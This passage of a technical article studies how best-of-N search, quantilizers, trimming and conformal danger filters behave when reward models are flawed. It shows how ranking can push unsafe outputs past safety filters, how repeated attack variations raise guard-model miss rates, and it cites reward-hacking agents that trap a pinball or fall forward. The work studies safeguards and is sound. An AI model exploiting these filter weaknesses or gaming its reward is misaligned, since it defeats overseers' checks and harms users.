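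Soft selection keeps all the candidates and chooses among them at random, with a preference for high scores. The same audit tested a version in which the probability of choosing a response at percentile u is proportional to e^(λu). At λ = 0 the choice is entirely random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. With λ tuned on half of the prompts, soft selection gained 0.68 points across all pairings and 9.2 across the failing six. The difference between soft selection and the cap was within the margin of error.

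HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best setting for either approach. It starts from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and so obtains an estimate of the value curve Q(u). For best-of-N it then solves

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which average true value changes as n increases. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it, because a larger n moves weight from lower percentiles to higher ones. At n = 6, the sign changes at about the 85th percentile. At the best n, the value gained above this percentile equals the value lost below it. For soft selection over percentiles, the corresponding condition is that true reward and percentile are uncorrelated among the outputs the system picks.

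Khalaf and colleagues state that the average true value has at most one peak or trough as n varies, so there is only one solution to find. That is true if Q itself has only one peak or trough, but not in general. Suppose outputs are worth 1 between the 30th and 80th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. The average true value of best-of-N is then 0.50 at one draw, 0.55 at two, 0.03 at 20 and 0.99 at 5,000. A search for the point where the rate of change is zero could settle on the trough. A designer who already has the labels can avoid this by plotting the whole curve.

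They also propose a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws N at random from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adds one. It is meant to maximize the proxy score for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution. It comes within 0.007 of the theoretical optimum on that measure and has only one parameter, μ. A percentile u then has density (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)), which increases up to u = 1, so the method does not treat the highest scores differently. In the runs with a gold reward model, the tuned methods reached the peak of the gold score and avoided the decline that follows it. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection.

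### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues approach the problem through worst-case theory. They assume a limit on the reward model's mean squared error, ε², over the base distribution, but no knowledge of where the errors lie. For any selection rule, let C be the average over the picked outputs of the ratio between an output's new and base probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among the picked outputs is at most

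√(C · ε²).

A rule that concentrates on a small part of the base distribution has a large C and a weak guarantee. With best-of-N, C grows with N, so this part of the guarantee gets worse as the search gets longer. In some cases, best-of-N provably loses at least an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, whatever N is. The best possible rule loses an amount proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these losses are 0.046 and 0.01 before multiplying by the constants.

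Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, maximizes the proxy score minus a penalty on C. The solution multiplies each output's base probability by

max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is the score, β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs below the threshold get nothing, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. Suppose five equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.6 and the top two answers get chances of 60% and 40%. With β = 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.43 and the top three get 47%, 37% and 17%.

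In practice the system draws one batch to find the threshold and a second to choose from, accepting each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. This takes about twice as many draws for the same N, and β needs tuning. But for a fixed β, the guarantee holds however many draws the system makes. On the grade-school problems, accuracy stayed level in longer searches, while best-of-N's accuracy declined.

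Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, measures how scores crowd towards the maximum and adjusts for each prompt how far it moves from a greedy rule towards this kind of pessimism. Gui and colleagues could not include either method in their audit because their data lacked the information both require, so their audit provides no like-for-like comparison with the cap.

### How much weight each remedy leaves at the top

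All these remedies reduce the weight on the highest scores without removing it. A fair comparison with trimming needs settings that select equally hard, so the table uses settings that put each rule's average pick at about the 94.5th percentile, the average for the band from the 90th to the 99th. These settings assume that each rule works on percentiles and has plenty of candidates.

| Rule | Picks from the top 1% | C in the error bound |
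|---|---|---|
| Band from the 90th to the 99th percentile | 0% | 11.1 |
| Quantilizer, top 11% | 9% | 9.1 |
| Pessimism, threshold at the 83.5th percentile | 12% | 8.1 |
| Best-of-17 | 16% | 8.8 |
| Soft selection, λ = 18 | 17% | 9.1 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 17 | 17% | 9.1 |

Every remedy except the trimmed band picks from the top 1% at least nine times as often as a random draw would. If a tenth of the top 1% were dangerous and nothing else were, best-of-17 would return a dangerous output 1.6% of the time, pessimism 1.2% of the time, and the trimmed band never. But if the errors could be anywhere, the band has the weakest guarantee and pessimism the strongest, because pessimism achieves the lowest possible C for a given average percentile.

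Pessimism in this sense is caution about unusual outputs in general. It spreads the choice over more of the base distribution, but the highest-scoring output is still the most likely pick. This makes it a weak substitute for discarding the highest-scoring outputs when there is a specific reason to distrust them.

The synthetic experiment of Khalaf and colleagues comes closest to the situation trimming is designed for. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and scored them with a proxy. The true reward was set equal to the proxy score up to a chosen percentile, then made to fall as the proxy score rose further. When this fall affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards. They did not test a hard cut, which should do even better in this set-up because every output below the chosen percentile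 has an accurate score.

An invented value curve illustrates the difference. An output's true value equals its percentile up to the 95th, then falls linearly to zero at the 100th. Each of the three trimming rules draws 50 candidates, discards those above a fixed percentile and returns the highest-scoring of the rest.

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 0.34 |
| Soft selection at its best setting | 0.70 |
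| Best-of-6, the best possible cap | 0.72 |
| Discard above the 99th percentile | 0.51 |
| Discard above the 95th percentile | 0.93 |
| Discard above the 90th percentile | 0.88 |

A cap on search has to keep nearly all picks out of the top 5%, which requires searching so little that many picks are mediocre. Discarding the top-scoring outputs avoids this trade-off if the cutoff is in the right place. Setting the cutoff five points too low does little harm, but setting it four points too high makes the method worse than the cap. The labelled answers that HedgeTune needs would also show where to put the cutoff, so no extra labels are needed.

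However, real reward models may seldom have such a curve. Gui and colleagues found two statistically supported rises and falls among learned reward models. These began at around the 67th and 75th percentiles, so discarding the top few percent of outputs would not remove them.

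## Filtering on a separate danger score

Trimming uses a very high usefulness score as an indirect sign of danger. The main alternative is to estimate danger directly. A second learned model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, scores each output for danger, and the system discards those with high danger scores regardless of their usefulness scores. This filter also needs a cutoff, but the designer can choose it based on the share of dangerous outputs it lets through.

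### Setting the threshold by rank

Conformal calibration sets the cutoff from a sample of outputs already known to be dangerous. For example, a designer with 199 such outputs finds the tenth-lowest danger score among them and blocks every new output that scores at or above it. This lets through at most 5% of new dangerous outputs, provided they resemble the 199.

The proof needs only a ranking argument.

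1. Add one new dangerous output to the 199, which makes 200. "Resemble" means that the 200 are exchangeable: every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this.
2. Rank all 200 by danger score from the lowest up, breaking ties at random. Nothing sets the new output apart from the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200.
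3. The new output passes the filter only if it scores below the tenth-lowest of the 199. At most nine of them can then score as low as it does, so its rank is 10 or less.
4. The chance of a rank of 10 or less is 10/200, or 5%.

With m known dangerous outputs and a tolerated miss rate α, the cutoff is the k-th lowest of their danger scores, where k is α(m + 1) rounded down. If k is zero, the sample is too small and the filter has to block everything. A 5% miss rate therefore requires at least 19 dangerous examples, a 1% rate at least 99, and a 0.1% rate at least 999.

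*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) reverses the same rule for robots that follow verbal instructions. Its score predicts how much a change to the robot's instructions will help, and the system makes the change only when the score is high enough. The threshold comes from cases where such changes did harm. With 199 such cases and a 5% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score among them.

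### What the 5% refers to

The proof assumes nothing about how good the danger score is. A score that is pure noise also meets the guarantee, by blocking about 95% of everything. How many valid outputs the filter blocks depends on how well the score separates them from dangerous ones. If both groups' danger scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a filter with a 5% miss rate has these costs:

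| Gap between the average danger scores, in standard deviations | Valid outputs blocked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.9% |

In the invented example from the start, discarding the top 100 outputs cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.33% and removed 9% of the valid outputs. A danger filter with a gap of three standard deviations blocks about the same share of valid outputs and lowers the risk to 0.08%, if danger scores are unrelated to usefulness scores within each group. With a gap of two, the filter lowers the risk to 0.12% but blocks over a third of the valid outputs.

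Real guard models may be near the useful end of this table. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. A small version of Llama Guard caught 98.6% of the risky questions and wrongly blocked 7.4% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation model caught only 46.0% and wrongly blocked 0.2%. Under the normal model, the gaps are about 3.6 standard deviations for Llama Guard and 2.8 for OpenAI's model. If each were set to miss 5% of risky questions, Llama Guard would block roughly 2% of harmless ones and OpenAI's model roughly 13%. However, the test used users' questions, and guard models may separate risky outputs from harmless ones less well.

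The 5% miss rate is the share of dangerous outputs that pass the filter. The share of passing outputs that are dangerous also depends on how often the prompt produces dangerous outputs. The filter with a gap of two standard deviations passes 5% of dangerous outputs and 64% of valid ones. If 0.2% of a prompt's outputs are dangerous and the rest are valid, fewer than 1 in 6,000 of those that pass are dangerous. If an attacker has found a prompt for which 95% of outputs are dangerous, about 60% of those that pass are dangerous, although the miss rate is still 5%.

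The 5% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 examples, about one set in 20 gives a cutoff whose true miss rate is above 7.8%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that their cutoff misses at most 5% has to set it at the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest, which blocks more valid outputs.

A designer who cares more about losing valid outputs can calibrate the cutoff on valid outputs and leave the miss rate uncontrolled. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for language models that sort emails into phishing and safe. With a target of 1% false alarms, conformal cutoffs stayed within the target on test emails of the same kind, while the other calibration methods were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average. A single cutoff can't guarantee both rates. If the scores of valid and dangerous outputs overlap too much, the designer needs a better danger score.

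### Error rates promised, obtained and paid for

Most published tests of conformal filtering on language models target false statements rather than dangerous ones. The system splits an answer into claims, scores each by how well supported it looks, and deletes those below a threshold. An answer counts as an error if any false claim remains. Calibration uses the highest score among each answer's false claims, so the ranking argument applies to whole answers.

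Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, compared three such filters on existing answers, mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to medical questions. All three matched a promised error rate of 5%, but the basic method kept 1% of the claims, a method with adjustable thresholds kept 18%, and their own method, MACI, kept 30%. At a promised rate of 20%, the methods kept 6%, 56% and 71%, respectively.

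MACI combines truth scores from three language models and multiplies the scores of the claims it would keep to estimate the chance that all of them are true. The basic method depends on the most convincing false claim in each answer, so one badly overrated claim can raise the threshold. Noh and colleagues prove, under a condition on how many scores lie near the threshold, that the share of claims kept approaches the share under perfect scores as the scoring error shrinks. This agrees with the table of gaps. Calibration provides the guarantee, and the quality of the score determines how many claims the filter has to discard to meet it.

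Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, on questions that the models answered after searching Wikipedia. They calibrated on only 30 questions at a time, so for a 5% error rate, the threshold is the highest score that any false claim received in the calibration set.

After filtering, about 2% to 3% of all answers contained errors, which was better than promised, but this counts answers with no claims left as free of errors, and 40% to 83% of answers ended up empty. Among the rest, 89% to 96% contained only supported claims, compared with 65% to 85% before filtering. The filter kept 11% to 43% of claims, and a rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that it removed between half and seven-eighths of the true ones. Each model checked its own claims, so "supported" means that the model judged them to be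 supported.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) filtered for something closer to danger in the ordinary sense. They used a language model as the filter and tested it on outputs that leaked a confidential system prompt or disclosed private information. Because many hosted models return only "block" or "allow", with no score to put a threshold on, they varied the filter's written instructions instead. They accepted a version only if a confidence limit on its miss rate, computed from labelled examples, was below the target. Of their two procedures, CPS writes all the candidate instructions in advance, while CRISP keeps rewriting them in response to the test results.

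| Study | Material and method | Error promised | Error obtained | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues | Medical answers, basic method | 5% | 5% | 1% of claims |
| Noh and colleagues | Medical answers, MACI | 5% | 5% | 30% of claims |
| Noh and colleagues | Biographies, MACI | 5% | 5% | 13% of claims |
| Rehman and Yeh | GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 5% | about 2% | 43% of claims |
| Rehman and Yeh | GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 5% | about 2% | 11% of claims |
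| Jawad and colleagues | Leaked system prompts, CPS | 30% | 21% | 78% of valid outputs |
| Jawad and colleagues | Leaked system prompts, CRISP | 30% | 8% | 60% of valid outputs |
| Jawad and colleagues | Private information, CPS | 30% | 15% | 97% of valid outputs |
| Jawad and colleagues | Private information, CRISP | 30% | 22% | 96% of valid outputs |

In the rows for Jawad and colleagues, the error is the share of violating outputs that pass. Their target of at most 30% is weak, and they report no output tests at a stricter one. They did try stricter targets on prompt-injection attacks, where CPS found no acceptable instructions in four of twelve settings.

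Deleting claims can also damage the rest of an answer when the claims depend on each other. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the filtered answer is then often incomplete or useless to the reader. A danger filter that blocks whole outputs avoids this problem, and the search can return another candidate instead.

### When new outputs differ from the calibration set

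The guarantee fails if new dangerous outputs tend to score lower than the old ones. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones, where the models made more false statements. The method was supposed to keep 80% of answers free of errors, but only 65% to 77% were, depending on the group of questions. Reweighting the calibration set to look more like the test set raised this to 75% to 84%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found that the guarantee failed when the data changed or distracting material was added.

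A single threshold can also hide differences between groups, as a single percentile for every prompt can. With an 80% guarantee and no change in the data, the basic method in the study by Noh and colleagues achieved 84% on the medical questions with the lowest risk of false claims and 73% on those with the highest. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this, but requires a labelled sample for each one.

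Labelled samples of dangerous outputs take a lot of work to collect. If 0.2% of a generator's outputs are dangerous, finding 199 of them by random sampling means checking about 100,000 outputs. Designers will be tempted to provoke dangerous outputs with hostile prompts instead, but the resulting outputs may be cruder and easier to detect than the ones the generator produces without such prompts.

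When a machine labels the outputs, its mistakes can make the measured risk too low. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies an upper limit on the risk of a model's outputs, but it defines that risk as the guard model's estimate, so an output that the guard model wrongly considers safe adds almost nothing to it. The benchmark in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses one toxicity model in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it as the machine to be calibrated, which at least makes the disagreement between the two measurable.

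Repeated tries are a problem even when no single output is unusual. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker submit up to 100 variations of an attack and counted the attack as successful if any variation passed. With instructions tuned only for average accuracy, the miss rate rose to 80%, within 40 tries for one tuning method and within 100 for another. The strictest instructions kept the miss rate at or below 7%, but they let through only 58% of harmless inputs in the ordinary test. The researchers treat the result as a check on robustness because their guarantee doesn't cover repeated tries.

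Even without an attacker, a search gives dangerous outputs repeated chances to pass the filter. Suppose one candidate in 100 is dangerous and the filter misses 5% of those, so one candidate in 2,000 is dangerous and passes. A batch of 256 candidates contains at least one of these about 12% of the time. If they always get the highest usefulness score, then even with the filter meeting its guarantee, the system returns a dangerous output on about 12% of queries, compared with 0.05% if it generated only one candidate per query.

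### How ranking can multiply a filter's mistakes

Wachi and colleagues' system draws N candidates, discards those that fail a learned safety filter, and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned output is unsafe despite passing the filter, and they work out when this happens.

For any reward level t, let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for a draw that is unsafe but passes. The probability that the system returns an unsafe output is then at least

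[1 − A(t)]^N − [1 − A(t) − B(t)]^N

and at most

1 − [1 − B(t)]^N + [1 − A(t) − B(t)]^N.

The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe passing candidate exceeds t and no safe one does, in which case the winner must be unsafe. The upper bound is one minus the probability that at least one safe passing candidate exceeds t and no unsafe one does, in which case the winner must be safe. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is unsafe, passes and exceeds t, and one in 10,000 is safe, passes and exceeds t. With 2,000 draws, the system returns an unsafe output between 71% and 98% of the time.

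The main theorem follows from the lower bound. If there are reward levels t_N such that

N · A(t_N) → 0 and N · B(t_N) → ∞ as N grows,

then the probability of returning an unsafe output approaches 1. In words, a longer search ends in failure if there are reward levels that safe candidates almost never reach but growing numbers of unsafe ones do. The toy problem discussed earlier is one such case, and the theorem holds however rare the unsafe candidates are.

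A filter's average accuracy therefore says little about how it will hold up in a long search. Wachi and colleagues show this with only two possible outputs. One is safe. The other is unsafe, turns up once in 1,000 draws, barely passes a filter with a threshold of 0.95, and gets a slightly higher reward. The filter's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model's can be smaller still. Yet a search with 3,000 draws returns the unsafe output 95% of the time. (This is also an ideal case for trimming, since discarding the top 0.1% of passing outputs by reward would remove the unsafe output and nothing else.)

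### The experiment with language models

To test the effect in practice, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B rated at least 95% likely to be safe and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They then used the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to check whether the selected response was unsafe.

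With a single draw, 9.1% of the responses that passed were unsafe, and with 256 draws, 13.4% of the selected responses were unsafe. Beaver's scores for the selected responses rose as the number of draws increased, while another language model's ratings, which covered both safety and usefulness, fell.

They then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. With Skywork, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as the search grew.

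| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe selections, one draw | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe selections, 256 draws | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| of which no safe response passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| of which an unsafe response outranked every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

In the great majority of failures, then, a safe response had passed the filter but an unsafe one received a higher reward. This part of the risk depends on the reward model and accounts for the whole difference between the two columns. Among responses that passed, the top rewards were higher for unsafe responses than for safe ones under Beaver, and the reverse was true under Skywork.

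Beaver showed the same pattern more weakly with a second filter, ShieldGemma. The unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, which is not much more than the margin of error on either figure. The comparison across search lengths is also slightly uneven, because all these percentages leave out cases where nothing passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, nothing passed in 14% of cases at one draw but only 1% at 256, so the longer search includes harder prompts. The comparison between Beaver and Skywork at 256 draws doesn't have this problem.

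The increase under Beaver is about one half, far short of the near-certainty that the theorem allows. That could be because 256 draws are too few, or because the tails differ too little on most prompts. All the prompts were also harmful requests, and far fewer responses to ordinary requests would be unsafe to begin with. The judge is a classifier too, so some of the 9.1% may be cases where Llama Guard was right and HarmBench's classifier was wrong.

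### Adding a top cut after the filter

Wachi and colleagues did not test trimming, so its effect here has to be inferred. Discarding the highest-reward responses among those that passed would probably help under Beaver, where selecting harder made unsafe responses more likely. It would probably do harm under Skywork, where selecting harder made the result safer.

The earlier formula for returning the runner-up gives a rough estimate of the effect of dropping the winner. Averaged over search lengths from 2 to 256 draws, the runner-up would be unsafe about 0.8 percentage points less often than the winner under Beaver and about 0.4 points more often under Skywork. These estimates ignore the change in how often nothing passes. Switching from Beaver to Skywork lowered the unsafe rate by 6.6 points at 256 draws, so a designer who could choose the reward model would gain far more from switching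 than from dropping the winner.

The small gain under Beaver is not surprising. The unsafe response to a harmful request is usually the one that does what the user asked, so a reward model that scores helpful answers highly will place unsafe responses throughout the upper ranks, not only at the very top.

A designer with a few hundred labelled responses can check which situation applies by comparing, for each prompt, the highest reward among the safe responses that passed the danger filter with the highest among the unsafe ones that passed. Without this check, discarding the highest-scoring responses after the filter is close to a guess, because the same filter and the same responses gave opposite trends with two reward models.

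### Limiting how hard the system selects

Wachi and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which limits how far selection can move away from a random choice among the outputs that passed. Let κ be the unsafe share of those outputs. Let C be the measure of concentration used for pessimistic selection, now taken relative to the outputs that passed, so that C = 1 means a purely random choice. They prove that the probability of returning an unsafe output differs from κ by at most

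√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)).

The proof starts from the fact that a selection rule multiplies the probability of each passing output y by a factor w(y), and these factors average 1. The change in the unsafe share is the average of (w(y) − 1) times (u(y) − κ), where u(y) is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of w, which is √(C − 1), times the standard deviation of u, which is √(κ(1 − κ)).

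The bound doesn't depend on the number of draws, so a longer search can't amplify the filter's mistakes any further as long as C stays fixed. But the bound is centred on κ. If 9.1% of the passing outputs are unsafe, a random choice among them is unsafe 9.1% of the time. Limiting concentration can't lower that figure, because the selection rule has no information about which outputs the filter wrongly admitted. Getting below κ requires a better filter or a ranking that happens to favour safe outputs.

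The bound is also loose. With κ at 9.1%, it allows an unsafe rate of 18% at C = 1.1 and 38% at C = 2. The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile has a C of 11.1, so the bound does not rule out any unsafe rate there.

Wachi and colleagues built on this with constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies pessimistic selection to the outputs that passed the filter. They first clip the rewards to a range of fixed width R, which keeps C at or below 1 + R/β, where β is the strength of the penalty on concentration. Under Beaver, the method stayed closer to the filter's own error rate than plain selection did.

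Under Skywork it did worse, with 8.7% unsafe selections at 256 draws compared with 6.8%, because it weakens the reward's influence whether that influence is good or bad. Skywork's highest-ranked responses were safer than average, and the method sometimes chose lower-ranked, less safe ones instead. This lost about four-fifths of the improvement over a single draw.

### Calibrating on the outputs the search selects

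The ranking argument also supports calibrating the filter on dangerous winners, though none of these studies tested this. The guarantee fails in a search because the filter is calibrated on ordinary dangerous outputs, but the system returns winners. A designer could instead run the search without a filter and collect 199 dangerous winners. The system would then filter only the winner of each search, returning nothing if the winner's danger score were at or above the tenth-lowest of the 199. New dangerous winners would resemble the calibration set, so at most 5% of them would pass. If a tenth of all winners were dangerous, at most 0.5% of queries would end with a dangerous output.

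This loses more useful outputs than filtering first, because the system returns nothing whenever it blocks a winner, even if the runner-up was good. If the system moved on to the runner-up or drew a new batch, the search would have another chance to find something the filter misses, and the 5% figure would no longer hold for the final output. The calibration also applies only to the generator, the reward model and the number of draws that produced the 199 winners.

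## Agents that act over many steps

A language model that answers a question makes one choice, so discarding the top 1% of outputs by score affects only that choice. A robot or software agent makes many choices in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The series of situations and actions is called a trajectory, and the rule that sets how likely each action is in each situation is called a policy. A designer has to decide whether to discard the top 1% of single actions or of whole trajectories, and the two methods behave very differently over 100 steps.

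### How a small cut compounds

Suppose the designer ranks the possible actions at every step of a 100-step task. The base policy is the multi-step counterpart of the base distribution. At each step, the percentile of its action among those it might have taken there is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever happened earlier. So it avoids the top 1% with probability 0.99 at each step, and throughout the task with probability

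0.99^100 = 0.366.

The other 63% of ordinary trajectories contain at least one top-1% action, so the rule forbids them. To forbid only 1% of trajectories, the designer would have to discard only the top 0.01% of actions at each step. Placing that cutoff to within 10% takes a million draws, by the earlier rule of thumb.

The worst-case multiplier on expected harm also compounds with each step. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 makes each action at most ten times as likely and doesn't change how the environment responds to it. Over 100 steps, a trajectory therefore becomes at most 10^100 times as likely.

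Trajectories reach this limit if all their actions are in the top 10%. The base policy would produce one of these about once in 10^100 attempts, but the stepwise quantilizer produces one every time. If all the cost comes from these trajectories, the expected cost rises by a factor of 10^100.

The designer can rank whole trajectories instead of individual actions. This means drawing complete trajectories from the base policy, ranking them by total score and picking one at random from the top 10%. No trajectory becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the single-choice theorem applies with its usual factor of ten, however long the task is.

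| Steps | Ordinary trajectories forbidden by a 1% cut at each step | Worst-case factor, top 10% at each step | Worst-case factor, 90th–99th band at each step | Worst-case factor, top 10% of whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 11.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3% | 1,000 | 1,372 | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 10^10 | 2.9 × 10^10 | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 10^100 | 3.8 × 10^104 | 10 |

The stepwise guarantee becomes useless by the third step. If 0.2% of the base policy's trajectories are dangerous, the bound on risk is 2% after one step and 20% after two, and it exceeds 100% after three. Most of this growth comes from the quantilizing. If an agent discarded only the top 1% at each step and sampled from the rest, the bound would grow by a factor of only 2.7 over 100 steps.

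The factor doesn't always compound. Taylor considered a series of independent games in which the total harm is the sum of the harm from each game. If the harm at each step depends only on the action taken there, and earlier actions don't affect later situations, each step's expected harm rises at most tenfold, and so does the total. The factor can compound only if harm depends on a combination of actions, or if early actions lead the agent into situations where harm is more common, and most long tasks probably allow both.

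### Moderate steps and extreme results

One answer to Altair's question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that taking 100 actions in a row, each at the 99th percentile, is not the same as choosing a 99th-percentile policy. The agent soon reaches situations that the base policy would rarely reach, and the usual guarantee no longer applies.

Taking the 99th-percentile action at every step is far more extreme than choosing a 99th-percentile trajectory. Suppose a trajectory's score is the sum of 100 independent step scores, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The total then has a standard deviation of ten points, so a trajectory at the 99th percentile scores about 23 points above average. An agent that takes the 99th-percentile action at every step scores 233 points above average, which the base policy would match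 about once in 10^119 attempts. Taking the 59th-percentile action at every step is enough to reach the 99th percentile of whole trajectories.

In this model, a stepwise cut forbids most ordinary trajectories because one step scores unusually high, but it permits total scores far beyond any ordinary trajectory's. If every action gains a little score by doing a little unnoticed harm, the harm can add up without any action reaching the cut.

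The writer doesn't dismiss the idea entirely. Curing cancer requires leaving the ordinary distribution anyway, and acting with some moderation at each step might have benefits that nobody understands well yet. This is a hope rather than an argument, but it identifies something that a guarantee based on the base distribution can't cover.

### Unusual achievements

The same answer contains the objection that a system restricted to likely actions can't do something very unlikely. Trimming makes this problem worse. Suppose the score ranks every successful trajectory above every failed one. If the base policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, a random pick from the top 10% of trajectories succeeds half the time, and discarding the top 1% first lowers that to 44%. If the base policy succeeds in only 0.5% of attempts, the untrimmed pick succeeds 5% of the time, but discarding the top 1% removes every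 successful trajectory.

A plain quantilizer can still achieve rare successes if the designer lowers q, but this weakens the safety guarantee. If the base policy succeeds at a task once in a million attempts, a success rate of one half requires q = 0.000002, which allows expected harm of up to 500,000 times the base policy's. Discarding the top 1% of trajectories rules out success entirely, because that 1% contains all the successful ones.

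A stepwise cut is less restrictive in this respect. It forbids achievements that need one brilliant action, but allows those that come from doing every step fairly well. A chess program could choose only moves that good human players often make and still beat all of those players, since none of them plays that well for a whole game. Some valuable work may also need only consistently good steps. Other work depends on a single idea that hardly anyone would have, and the cut removes the action that would carry it out.

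The designer could also look for a base policy that succeeds often enough that success is not unusual. Discarding the highest-scoring outputs then reduces performance only a little, but safety depends mainly on whether that policy is trustworthy.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on multi-step tasks in 2019, ranking whole trajectories. He adapted three environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for training agents, so that the proxy score diverged from the true value.

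| Environment | Proxy score | True value | What the score-maximizing agent did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | How far right the car is at each time step | One point lost for every time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
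| Video Pinball | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | 380 |

The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations by playing by hand. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public dataset of people playing Atari.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy score. In describing his methods, he gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but he plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

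In all three environments, the maximizing agent achieved a high proxy score but a low true value, and the quantilizers achieved a higher true value than it did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory offered a guarantee only in pinball, because there the true value could never exceed the proxy score. Carey suggests that practice might differ from theory because the quantilizers saw only a sample from the base distribution and copied the selected part of it imperfectly. The sample sizes support this explanation, since the top 1% amounts to 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and about four in pinball.

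The Hopper result counts somewhat against trimming. The only quantilizer that clearly beat imitation was trained on only the top 1% of demonstrations, which trimming would have discarded. But people produced those demonstrations while trying to play well, and among them a greater forward lean went with better performance. A machine searching for the greatest lean found a different way to achieve it. The highest-ranked human attempts can therefore be good even when the top results of a machine's search are not.

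These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The imitating networks for two of the tasks had only two layers of 20 units. Robotics researchers have since built large pretrained policies and begun to select among their proposed actions while the robot is working, which again raises the problem of ranking at every step.

### Best-of-N in a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system repeatedly picks the best-scoring of N movements proposed by such a model. They tested the model π0.5 on LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to move objects without gripping them wrongly or touching obstacles or human hands.

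The 60 cases consisted of 20 instructions, each at three levels of difficulty, and the robot attempted each case ten times in every condition. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a verifier chose one. The robot carried it out for five control steps before the next decision. An attempt lasted up to 200 control steps, so it could involve up to 40 selections.

The verifier was a physics simulator that predicted the next five steps of each proposed movement. It gave equal weight to a safety score and a score for progress on the task. Khattar and colleagues then either added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. These errors affected only the scores, not the robot's actual movements.

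More search still helped a little on average across the three errors and all 60 cases. The robot completed the task without a safety violation in 43.8% of attempts at N = 1 and 47.0% at N = 75, while violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of attempts. With an accurate verifier, the robot completed the task safely in 49.8% of attempts at N = 75, and violations occurred in 4.5%. The errors removed about half of the improvement in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

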